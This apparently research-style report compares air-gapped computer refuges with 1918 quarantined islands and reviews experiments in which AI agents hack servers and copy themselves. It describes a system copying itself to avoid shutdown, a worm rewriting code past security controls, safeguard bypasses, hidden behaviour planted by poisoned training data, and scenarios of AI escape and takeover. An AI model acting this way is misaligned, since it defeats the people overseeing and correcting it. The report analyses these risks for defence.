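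People carried Stuxnet onto offline computers on portable media. Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems* describes operatives bringing it in on a USB device. Researchers at the security company Symantec thought a contractor might have brought it in, perhaps unknowingly. The worm then damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it might have destroyed about 1,000 of them.

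Stuxnet also spread far beyond Natanz. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. Most had nothing to do with uranium, and the worm did them little harm. The air gap at Natanz failed against an attacker who had a specific target, good intelligence and plenty of time, and who could accept many stray infections.

### Surveys of breaches

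The security company ESET (2021) compared every publicly known set of malicious programs built to attack isolated networks. It found 17, four of which became known in the first half of 2020. All 17 attacked Windows computers and used USB drives to carry data into or out of the networks.

Laboratory experiments have shown that data can also leave an isolated computer without any drive or cable, but ESET found no confirmed attack that had used such a method. An organisation that controls its portable media therefore closes the route that every known toolkit has used, though attackers might turn to other methods if that route stopped working.

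Some attacks need a collaborator inside the building. In others, an employee unknowingly carries an infected drive between an office computer and an isolated one. Either way, a person has to cross the air gap, often more than once if the attackers want to steal files or send new instructions. About half of the toolkits could only send information out, so their makers had to decide in advance what the programs would do. This limit may matter less for AI-driven worms.

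Breaking into an isolated network takes much more effort than breaking into a connected one. *ESET Research GoldenJackal APT group with air gap capable tools targets systems* (2024), a press release reposted by Version 2, states that only sophisticated groups running long campaigns have built tools to do this, and that their purpose is always espionage. The sabotage at Natanz contradicts the second claim. GoldenJackal, which came after the 17 cases, stole information from isolated European government systems on at least three occasions, according to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*.

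An air gap stops most attackers because these attacks are expensive and most attackers have easier targets. But malware might still get onto an isolated network without a determined spy. In 2008 an infected flash drive plugged into a laptop at a base in the Middle East led to a serious breach of the US military's classified networks. The program responsible is one of ESET's 17, but experts still disagree about who made it.

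### An air gap with exceptions

Japan's army keeps classified information on a closed network and brings in outside data on USB drives when necessary. TechNews' *隨身碟藏中國病毒，日本自衛隊系統遭侵入一年未察覺* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, reports that staff used infected drives on the classified system for almost a year. The army found out in February 2025, when someone at a headquarters in Itami noticed a computer running slowly.

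*Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan's Army* (BenLurkin, 2026), a repost of a Newsweek article, reports that six of eight drives carried the malware. Staff had connected them to more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data. The rules required a virus scan when a drive arrived and again during use.

In June 2026 Nikkei reported that someone had delivered the drives to the army during earthquake relief work in March 2024. But in September the army announced that its own personnel had brought them in without going through official purchasing, according to the Japanese security news report *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明* (三村, 2026). Nobody had scanned the drives before use, and investigators could not trace their origin.

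An air gap with regular exceptions like these resembles the partial quarantines of 1918. A virus scan, like a port doctor's inspection, can miss an infection that shows no known signs. In Japan, as at Apia, nobody did even this check properly.

The number of exceptions to a site's isolation matters, as it did when islands admitted travellers. Suppose an isolated site accepts ten drives a week, or 5,200 in ten years, and one in a thousand carries malware that could infect it. If scans stop 90% of the infected drives, an average of about 0.5 get through over the decade, and the site has a 59% chance of staying clean. If scans stop 99%, the chance is 95%. If the malware is new and no scan recognises it, the chance is under 1%. These inputs are invented, but they show how a site can stay clean for years under rules that are too weak to protect it for a decade.

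A strict quarantine is harder to apply to computers than to travellers. A traveller with influenza eventually falls ill or stops being infectious, but malware on a drive can stay dormant indefinitely and still spread afterwards. NotPetya, for example, lay dormant in Ukraine for five days. Delaying the use of a drive helps only if scanners are updated to detect the malware in the meantime. The safest rule is to let nothing in, but this also keeps new data and software fixes from reaching the isolated computers.

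### Offline backups

A backup can be kept offline more strictly than a working computer because nobody needs to use the backup every day. Powell concluded from Maersk's experience that "there is no such thing as online backup any more", since attackers target connected copies too. Banks recommended disconnecting backups in weekly rotation.

In the United States, the *#StopRansomware Guide* (2023), from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and other agencies, similarly tells organisations to keep encrypted backups offline and test them regularly. Ransomware, which locks up data so criminals can demand payment, often searches for backups it can reach and deletes or encrypts them.

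Survey data support the warning. In 2024 the security company Sophos published *The impact of compromised backups on ransomware outcomes*, based on answers from 2,974 people whose organisations had been hit by ransomware in the previous year. Attackers tried to damage the backups in 94% of cases and succeeded in 57% of those attempts, so just over half of the victims had their backups compromised.

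Among victims whose backups survived, 46% recovered fully within a week, compared with 26% of those whose backups did not. Better preparation in other ways among organisations that protect their backups probably explains some of the difference. Sophos also sells protection against such attacks. The larger problem is that the figures combine offline and connected backups, so they measure how often backups fail overall but not how much safer the offline ones are.

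Even an offline backup has to be connected when someone updates it. Rotating backups keeps at least one copy disconnected at all times, so a sudden attack cannot reach them all. Rotation works less well against malware that stays dormant at first. Idaho National Laboratory warns that backups made after an infection can hamper recovery, because they may preserve the malware along with the data.

If Maersk had kept two sets of backups for its Ukrainian server and swapped them once a week, the disconnected set might still have been infected. NotPetya arrived in an update five days before it struck, so the chance that the disconnected set already contained that update would have been about five in seven. Keeping several older copies offline would solve this, but restoring from one of them would lose more recent work.

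### Missing cases

Incident reports describe failures far more often than successes. If malware never reaches an isolated network, the owner has nothing to investigate and no reason to tell anyone. Maersk's surviving server is well known only because the company needed it so badly. Other computers must have missed NotPetya because they were switched off or unplugged, but nobody had reason to write about them.

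In their studies of American towns, Markel and colleagues searched for places that had escaped influenza, whereas ESET searched for tools that had breached isolated networks, so the two samples are biased in opposite directions. The chance that an air gap will fail cannot be calculated from ESET's 17 toolkits, because nobody knows how many isolated networks exist or how many each toolkit entered.

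Some breaches of isolated networks are probably going undetected, and others may be known only to the victims, which makes isolation look safer than it is. Security companies discover most new malware through reports that their products send back over the internet, and an isolated computer sends none. Several toolkits were in use for years before anyone exposed them. One dating from 2005 became public only in 2014, according to SecurityWeek. The US government waited until 2010 to acknowledge the 2008 breach of its military networks.

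Companies with ordinary networks also keep quiet about infections. Powell said NotPetya had hit two large American companies harder than it hit Maersk, and that neither had disclosed it. He said it had damaged about 600 companies, while Banks said it had targeted 7,000.

These two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. A fair test would require listing connected and disconnected computers before an outbreak and checking all of them afterwards. Maersk's count in Copenhagen provides the connected side of that comparison, since nearly every computer in that office was on the network.

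## Experiments with AI systems that copy themselves

NotPetya carried attacks that people had written in advance, and it could run on almost any Windows computer. Self-copying AI could work out a new attack for each computer, but it has to transfer a large model and find a machine powerful enough to run it.

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models private, so those models would have to steal their own weights before they could copy themselves. Most experiments on self-copying therefore use open-weight models, each connected to an agent program that turns its output into commands on a computer.

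### Copying with access already given

The UK's AI Security Institute tested the skills needed for self-copying separately. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of tasks such as obtaining computing power, extracting a model's weights and staying on a machine for a long time. They tested five leading models and found no credible threat of self-copying, although the models completed many of the component tasks.

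In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai told 32 AI systems to copy themselves onto another machine and gave each system ten trials. A trial succeeded if the copy ran independently and answered requests. Eleven systems succeeded at least once. The smallest successful models had about 14 billion parameters (roughly, weights) and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. The group's earlier paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), had reported success in over half of trials with two models.

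The count of eleven is imprecise because a success rate of 10% means one success in ten trials. A system that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten trials, so repeating the experiment could easily give a slightly different count.

The task was also much easier than spreading through the world's computers. The researchers gave each system access to its target, so no system had to find a target or break into one. The two "machines" were separate environments on one physical server.

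In some of Pan and colleagues' trials, a system working on another task found signs that people meant to shut it down and copied itself before they could, without being asked to. Most research on self-copying measures whether a model can do it when told to, not whether it would try on its own.

### Breaking in and then copying

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Palisade Research, an American non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities. The researchers told each agent to break into a web server, obtain login details and install a working model there. Each server had one easily exploited weakness and no defences. The table shows the share of runs in which the newly installed model answered requests, excluding runs in which the agent refused the task.

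| Model attempting the task | Model it copied | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
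| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% |

The Qwen models are open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the last number in each name is the number of parameters in billions. Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Air and colleagues use the Claude and GPT results to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do when they catch up.

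They may catch up quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 nine months after Opus 4, and the success rate rose from 6% to 81% between the two models. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an expert, Casanova-Mazet, who considers this pace the new finding. Model size mattered less than in the Fudan experiments, since the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model did better than an older Qwen model more than four times as large.

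Refusals greatly lowered some of these success rates. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it succeeded in 7% of all runs. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 and succeeded in 15%. But refusals offer little protection against someone who builds a worm from an open-weight model, because that person can reword the instructions or alter the model until it complies.

A worm can also spread with a low success rate if it can make enough attempts. Like an epidemic, it grows only if each copy produces more than one further copy on average. A copy that succeeds in 19% of attempts needs six attempts to pass that threshold, and one that succeeds in 6% needs 17. It must find enough vulnerable machines and go unnoticed during those attempts.

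Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make copies. Qwen3.5-122B, running on machines that earlier agents had set up, succeeded in 9% of runs against a second target and 6% against a third. In a separate demonstration, they gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without further human help.

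The researchers had already put the address of the next target on each machine, so the copies did not have to search the internet for it. If the model had a one in three chance at each step, as it did against the first server, a chain of three steps would succeed about once in 27 attempts.

### A worm in a simulated company

In June 2026, a team led from the University of Toronto published *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which tested a worm that had to find its own targets. The team built a simulated company network of 33 virtual machines (software imitations of separate computers), including Linux and Windows machines and internet-connected devices. The team gave each machine at least one common weakness, such as a known software flaw or a default password.

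The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large AI models. It started on one machine, with no map of the network or list of its weaknesses. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each, gave the worm no human help, and averaged the results.

| Stage | Average per run | Share of the 33 machines |
|---|---|---|
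| Weaknesses correctly identified | 31.3 | Not comparable |
| Machines under the worm's full control | 23.1 | 70.0% |
| Machines running a copy | 20.4 | 61.8% |

Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but by their own counts the share is 70.0%, or 23.1 of the 33 machines. The figure of 73.8% is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses found. Their figure of 61.8% for copying is correct.

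The worm reached an average of 5.1 generations and a maximum of seven, with each generation copied by the one before. Attempts to take over a machine succeeded only 44% of the time, mostly because the model made mistakes in its code, but other copies could try again. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance, at least one of three would succeed 82% of the time. But the worm controlled only 70% of the machines after a week, so some machines must have been much harder to take over than others.

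In these runs, the worm copied its agent program but not the model. Guan and colleagues had only 30 GPUs, so they ran the model for all the simulated networks on a shared pool. In a separate test on machines with their own GPUs, the worm installed both the model and the agent program in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). The main experiment therefore measures how well the worm spread when it already had computing power, while the separate test shows that it could often set up more.

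The researchers also wrote tools that handled much of the copying, because the model kept making errors when it tried to install the necessary software by itself. With these tools, the worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it controlled. The result therefore depended on skilled programmers as well as on the model, though someone building a real worm could write such tools too.

Unlike NotPetya, the Toronto worm could exploit flaws disclosed too late to be in its model's training data. Guan and colleagues added three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026 and let the worm read public information about those flaws. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Fixing one known flaw, which could stop an ordinary worm, would therefore not stop this kind.

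It was also much slower than an ordinary worm. It took about five days to reach half of 33 machines, whereas NotPetya spread through Maersk's global network in seven minutes. The model has to run hundreds of times for each target, which gives defenders time to notice. Guan and colleagues expect this delay to shrink as models and chips improve.

### Cheap devices instead of data centres

The Toronto worm needed at least one powerful GPU. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman concluded in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be only months away from copying themselves across household devices instead, such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes.

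One experiment tested whether TV boxes could run an AI model at all. Researchers divided Google's Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion parameters, among 15 boxes that each cost about $55 and had 4 GB of memory. The model produced 0.39 tokens, or fragments of words, per second. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. The researchers divided the model themselves, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report, so the experiment did not test whether the model could spread.

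In another test, a model with nine billion parameters installed another small model on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that small models did better when earlier generations left them notes. Their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A worm that passed on such notes could become better at spreading without any change to its weights.

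The full test of spreading used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. It was the only open-weight model tested that completed every step. However, it installed a model with eight billion parameters on the devices rather than copying itself. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it.

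The devices also had an open connection that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper limit on real-world success. They admit that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). They estimate that if small models keep improving at the same rate, one will match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026. They expect such a worm to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days, but to be hard to stop because it would have no central server to switch off.

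Even a very large outbreak on household devices would have little computing power. Criminals have infected more than two million devices, mostly TV boxes and cheap routers, with a program called Kimwolf. 华尔街见闻 reports Anthropic's calculation that the same number of devices could run 133,000 copies of the model, one for every 15 devices, and produce 80,000 tokens per second in total. That is about as much as 40 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre GPU, would produce. At the measured speed of 0.39 tokens per second per copy, the total would be only 52,000 tokens per second, or about 26 H100s.

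### What the copies needed

All four groups supplied a connection to the target and either access to it or a way in. The computing requirements differed much more.

| Experiment | Connection to the next machine | Way in | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan | Both environments on one server | Access given | Enough on the target to run the model |
| Palisade | Address supplied | One easy weakness per server | One or two data-centre GPUs per copy |
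| Toronto | Every machine could reach every other | At least one weakness per machine | One GPU with 80 GB of memory, shared over the network |
| Anthropic, simulated devices | All eight on one network | Open connection with no login | The device for the small model, a separate server for GLM-5.2 |

A model's size can also make it hard to move. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen3.6-27B takes up about 54 GB. Sending it takes around seven minutes over a fast office connection of one gigabit per second, but six hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. An unexplained transfer of that size could alert anyone monitoring the network. Larger models are even harder to move and need more memory on the receiving machine.

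The Toronto worm's design avoids much of this difficulty. Its model was small enough to run on one GPU, and machines without a GPU needed only the agent program, which sent its prompts to a machine that had one. A worm like this would need to transfer the model to only a few powerful computers. But the copies on weaker machines would stop working if they lost their connection to every machine with a GPU.

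Some models are small enough that file size is not a problem, but they are not very capable. Saxton put a one-billion-parameter model, a file of only 768 MB, on the small computer that controls his house lights. He gave the model a list of three devices it could control, and it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. Zhou and Freeman likewise found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

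A worm can also download parts of itself. Some agents in the Palisade tests, most often Claude Opus 4.6, found that the Qwen model was publicly available and downloaded it from Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, instead of copying it from the first machine. The Toronto worm downloaded the extra software it needed from a local store that imitated the internet. On a network without internet access, a worm would have to bring the model and any extra software with it.

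### Objections to the experiments

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's experiment was "engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the targets required no login.

The objection that the AI was told to copy itself matters if the worry is that AI will do so on its own initiative, but much less if the worry is that a person will release a worm on purpose, since that person would also launch it and tell it to spread.

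The planted weaknesses are a bigger problem, because every machine in Toronto had one. None had antivirus software or an active firewall. If only one machine in ten had had a weakness, the worm would have had about three targets instead of 33. At the same success rate, it would have copied itself to about two of them and wasted time on the 30 machines without a weakness. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the worm could find scarce targets or survive against defenders. They also deliberately left out features that would have helped it hide, so a real worm could be harder to detect.

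They reply that the weaknesses themselves were realistic, because most real attacks use known flaws and careless settings. Newer models may also depend less on easy targets. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next open-weight model, could build complete attacks on its own, and that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks. None of these studies tested a self-copying worm using a model that strong on a well-defended network.

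None of the four studies included a disconnected machine among its targets. The closest thing to a test of isolation was the barrier around the Toronto experiment. Guan and colleagues blocked outgoing traffic at both the virtual machines and the servers that ran them, using controls the worm could not change. This precaution was sensible because the worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get past security controls inside the test network. The worm never spread outside the laboratory, but it had 33 vulnerable machines to attack inside, so this is only weak evidence that isolation would hold against a worm built to break it.

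## Whether offline systems could be refuges from self-copying AI

The worms in these experiments were connected to every machine they attacked. An offline refuge would have to stay out of reach, perhaps for years, while an AI looked for a way in. Researchers who study rogue AI, meaning AI that operates outside anyone's control, disagree about how much isolation would help.

### The case for offline refuges

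Software cannot enter a computer unless something carries it there, such as a cable, a radio link, a memory stick or a person at the keyboard. Laboratory tricks can get data out of an isolated computer, but they cannot put software onto a clean one, because it has no program listening for a hidden signal. In *The Galactica option* (2026), the writer Robin Sloan therefore suggests that the defence against AI hackers should include disconnecting things. Sloan thinks most things do not need to be online, from home refrigerators to electricity substations. Sloan estimates that disconnecting them would improve security about a thousandfold, which is a guess, and acknowledges that someone still carried a USB stick in to Iran's isolated centrifuges.

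Vermeer and Heitzenrater, two researchers at RAND, make a more technical argument in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*. They start from the idea that even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would be bound by the limits of computation, information theory and physics. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, sending a message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. As AIvan's assumed abilities grow, Alice and Bob move their encryption keys offline, shield their equipment against radio leaks and adopt encryption that resists quantum computers. Finally they use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. To anyone without the key, every possible message of that length is equally likely, so greater intelligence does not help AIvan.

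Applying the argument to refuges is an inference, and it gives a weaker result. A one-time pad is mathematically guaranteed to keep a message secret, but no mathematical guarantee keeps a working computer uninfected if it accepts files from outside. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want defences that take an AI time and effort to overcome and make it more likely that someone notices the attack, but they do not promise perfect security.

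A self-copying AI also needs hardware that can run it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. It might survive in one region with only some of these. An isolated office has power but probably lacks a graphics processor like the one the Toronto worm used, so a capable model could not run there.

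Unsuitable hardware can keep an AI from running in a refuge such as the office, but malware written by an AI elsewhere could still destroy the refuge's data. The malware could be an ordinary program that fits on any memory stick and needs no model to run. NotPetya wrecked Maersk's network without any AI.

Another advantage of refuges is that a set of them can work even if most fail. More than a decade ago Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played an AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. According to *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a critical commentary on RAND's work, the "AI" often won, but the gatekeeper won some of the time. That record would be poor for containing an AI, since one escape is enough, but it might be good for a set of refuges, because one that holds can preserve what the others lose, as Maersk's server in West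 Africa did. This too is an inference, and it draws on an experiment in which a human played the AI.

Current AI systems also lack some of the skills they would need to get into isolated sites. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents were much weaker at tasks that required stealth, strategic judgement and predicting what an adversary would do. Air and colleagues add that current systems may have no lasting motive to copy themselves. A refuge meant to last ten years cannot safely rely on either limitation, since newer models did far better than older ones in Air and colleagues' copying test.

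### The case against

*Hardening against AI takeover* objects that people have already beaten many of the safeguards RAND recommends. Stuxnet, for example, crossed an air gap. Shielding a room against radio signals doesn't help if an AI persuades someone to carry a drive out of it, and a slow connection may still be fast enough for an attack. We should not expect measures that human attackers can defeat to stop a superintelligence.

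Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion is uncertain and risks exposing the AI, especially if several people have to approve an action. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of persuading any one employee, and three must agree. If their decisions are independent, its chance is 0.1%, but it would be higher if all three received the same forged order from their manager. Even at 0.1% per site, an AI that tried this at 1,000 sites would have a 63% chance of succeeding at one or more. That would be disastrous if every site guarded the same secret, but a network of refuges would lose only about one site.

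An AI may not need to persuade anyone of anything unusual. Japanese soldiers plugged unscanned drives into classified computers without any AI encouraging them.

A rogue AI could also search for sites it had not reached. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) expect a kind of natural selection in which copies that hide well, earn money and resist interference outcompete the rest. This selection alone would probably not produce copies that specialise in crossing air gaps, because the internet offers far more machines for less effort. The bigger danger to a refuge is an AI that plans ahead and sees isolated people as a threat to its goals. It could look for them in job advertisements, suppliers' invoices and building permits, since isolated sites still hire staff and buy equipment.

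An AI would lose very little by waiting. Gruetzemacher describes how one might survive a worldwide crackdown by splitting its weights among many consumer devices and leaving a small program to monitor the news. When the program found signs that governments were relaxing their controls, it would reassemble the model and give it a prompt written before the crackdown. The revived AI would be slow because its parts would be spread across many devices, but it would have information about how the last attempt failed. Gruetzemacher offers this as a possibility, and no AI is known to have done it.

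The most serious objection is that a clean computer does not protect its owner. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, held in 2025, participants played the US government's senior security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents that took control of robots, drones, and the systems that run water and power supplies. A family with an offline laptop would lose its water along with everyone else. *Hardening against AI takeover* adds nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, poisoned food and hacked cars to the threats. It describes a scenario in which an AI kills 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, to frighten the rest into submission. Beckstead's doubt that shelters would survive runaway AI applies at least as strongly to a room of disconnected computers.

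Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the bleakest view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Vermeer and Heitzenrater describe it, the book concludes that humans have no tools that could reliably stop a superintelligence. Gruetzemacher thinks this belief explains why so few people have planned for an emergency. Gruetzemacher also distinguishes cases where regaining control would be impossible from those where it would be extremely costly.

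Offline refuges would be most useful against an AI that can overrun the internet but cannot overcome every isolated group. People could clean a weaker AI off their connected computers without needing a refuge, and an AI strong enough to defeat every government could probably find the refuges as well. The two sides are really disagreeing about how likely the middle case is, and nobody has good evidence. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are building emergency shutdown systems, but researchers do not yet know whether people could stop an AI designed to evade them.

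### Comparing air gaps with quarantined islands

The refuges of 1918 had to close before influenza arrived, stay closed, supply themselves and survive reopening. An air gap makes closing in time easier, because people can build a system offline and leave it that way without needing a warning. Gunnison, by contrast, could not have closed its roads permanently in case a pandemic came.

Systems that stay online until an emergency are at greater risk. Maersk's staff had no chance to unplug its computers before NotPetya reached them, though people might have time to disconnect from a worm as slow as Toronto's if they noticed it. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers for AI failures that spread too quickly for people to stop, designed to disconnect the system if the breakers themselves fail. In August 2026 the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, according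 to Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026).

Staying closed would be harder for a computer system than it was for an island. In 1918 the virus went wherever ships happened to take it, though desperate people in canoes deliberately headed for American Samoa. A capable AI could choose its carriers, time their arrival, and learn from each failed attempt. It might also try harder as it ran out of easier targets.

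Isolated computers need few supplies if their work does not change. Spare parts keep for years, and a generator can provide power as long as it has fuel. But replacement parts come from factories outside the refuge, and modern parts often contain their own software. A data centre's staff also need food and medicine, and unlike Gunnison's ranchers, they cannot feed themselves.

The comparison with influenza is weakest when it comes to reopening. An epidemic wave passes because the people it infects become immune or die, so an island that waits long enough can often reopen more safely. Infection does not make computers immune, and AI copies persist until someone removes them or the machines they run on fail.

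Removing every copy of a self-copying AI might be impossible. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) say that copies on personal computers would be much harder to shut down than copies in data centres, and they rate the technology for monitoring consumer computers as barely developed. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence.

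In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer considers three drastic measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. One is shutting down the internet, which Vermeer thinks is unlikely to work completely. A forum post, *AI takeover failsafes and their counters*, lists some likely gaps in such a shutdown, including satellite links and AI models that already run offline.

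Another option is to explode a nuclear weapon high above the Earth, creating an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics over a wide area. The pulse would also endanger the refuges, because an air gap does not protect a computer from it. Only machines with suitable shielding would probably survive.

The third option is to use specialised AI against the rogue one. A "hunter/killer" AI would seek out and delete its copies, while "digital vermin" would fill computers and compete with it for processing power. Gruetzemacher points out that a hunter would probably need as much freedom as the AI it hunted. Vermeer is unsure whether the vermin could compete.

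If none of this worked, Gruetzemacher thinks people could still be nearly certain of removing the AI by replacing the world's network and computing equipment. They could also leave the networks off indefinitely. A refuge might therefore have to wait for years, and its machines would miss the security fixes released in that time. Like the people of Niue, they would be unusually vulnerable when their isolation ended. The wait could still be worthwhile if someone outside developed a reliable way to detect and remove the AI, as it was for islands that stayed isolated until COVID-19 vaccines arrived.

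### How long a group of refuges might last

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether refuges fail separately or together. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often a determined AI would breach an isolated site. Suppose there are 1,000 sites, each with a 20% chance of being breached in any year, and a breached site is lost for good. If the breaches are independent, the number left after ten years is about

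1,000 × 0.8¹⁰ = 107.

Now suppose that one supplier provides software to every site, and has a 5% chance each year of being compromised in a way that destroys them all. The chance that this happens within ten years is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

The table adds two variations.

| Assumption | After ten years |
|---|---|
| Independent breaches, 20% a year | About 107 sites remain |
| Independent breaches, 20% a year for five years, then 40% | About 25 sites remain |
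| 20% a year, plus one supplier shared by all the sites | 40% chance that none remain, 60% chance that about 107 do |
| 20% a year, plus four independent suppliers with 250 sites each | 2.6% chance that none remain |

If breaches are independent, the chance of losing all 1,000 sites in ten years is too small to matter. Even if the AI became twice as good at breaching them halfway through, about 25 would survive. The shared supplier is far more likely to cause total loss than the individual breaches are, although its yearly risk is only a quarter as large. Building more sites would not help, since 10,000 sites with the same supplier would still have a 40% chance of total loss.

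Using four suppliers helps a great deal, but only if they are independent. Two companies may sell different products built on the same AI model or the same free software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, cites an experiment in which researchers poisoned a small fraction of a model's training examples. This planted a hidden behaviour that survived later training and leaked confidential information more than 80% of the time. Every organisation that built an agent on that model would inherit the behaviour, however carefully it checked its own work.

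The number of independent sites that survive also depends on how long the danger lasts. About 800 would remain if it ended after one year, as influenza's worst waves did in most places, but the expected number would fall to one if it lasted 31 years.

### AI models inside isolated networks

An organisation can also deliberately bring AI across its own air gap. The clearest evidence of this comes from the US military. In July 2025 the Pentagon hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). By September 2026 advanced models were handling classified work, and the department was about to finish moving all such work from Anthropic's models to other companies', according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

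Classified work normally runs on networks kept apart from the public internet, though "classified" and "air-gapped" are not synonyms. Some classified networks link many sites, so a problem inside one could spread widely without crossing to the internet. Companies can also install AI on isolated networks, though there is no public count of how many have done so. An open-weight model needs no connection once someone has copied it onto a suitable computer.

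An air gap keeps outside AI from reaching these models, but it does not remove a fault or hidden instruction that was already in a model when it arrived. An island has the same problem if it closes its port after an infected passenger has landed. Scanning a model's weights for viruses does not show how the model will behave. Testing the model first may miss a hidden behaviour that appears only in circumstances the tests did not include.

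Installing AI also removes a protection that isolated sites used to have, because the powerful processors a site buys for its own AI could run a rogue copy too. The installed model may itself have permission to read files, write software and run commands. If it misbehaved, it would start with access that an outside attacker might take months to gain.

An AI copying itself within an offline network would still have no route out, so it could not send secrets to an accomplice or download new tools, and the network's owners could switch off the whole site. Reid and colleagues recommend limits on the computing power an agent can use and the number of copies that can run, and suggest choosing a model too weak to replicate. These limits would be easier to enforce on an isolated network than on the internet, because one organisation owns all the machines.

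Replacing a model creates another risk, because the new one has to be brought across the air gap. The Pentagon's move away from Anthropic means bringing new models into classified systems, and probably new software and engineers to support them. Regular updates would create the same risk. A site that updates its AI every month would make 120 large transfers across its air gap in ten years.

An air gap can also keep AI in. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) recommends an air-gapped machine for studying rogue AI in realistic conditions. That is a sensible setup, but the machine should not be anywhere near a refuge's computers, because an air gap that encloses both cannot protect the clean computers from the AI.

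### Protecting data, services and lives

How useful an offline refuge would be depends on whether its owners want to preserve data, keep essential services running or keep people alive. An air gap is much better at preserving data than at keeping people alive.

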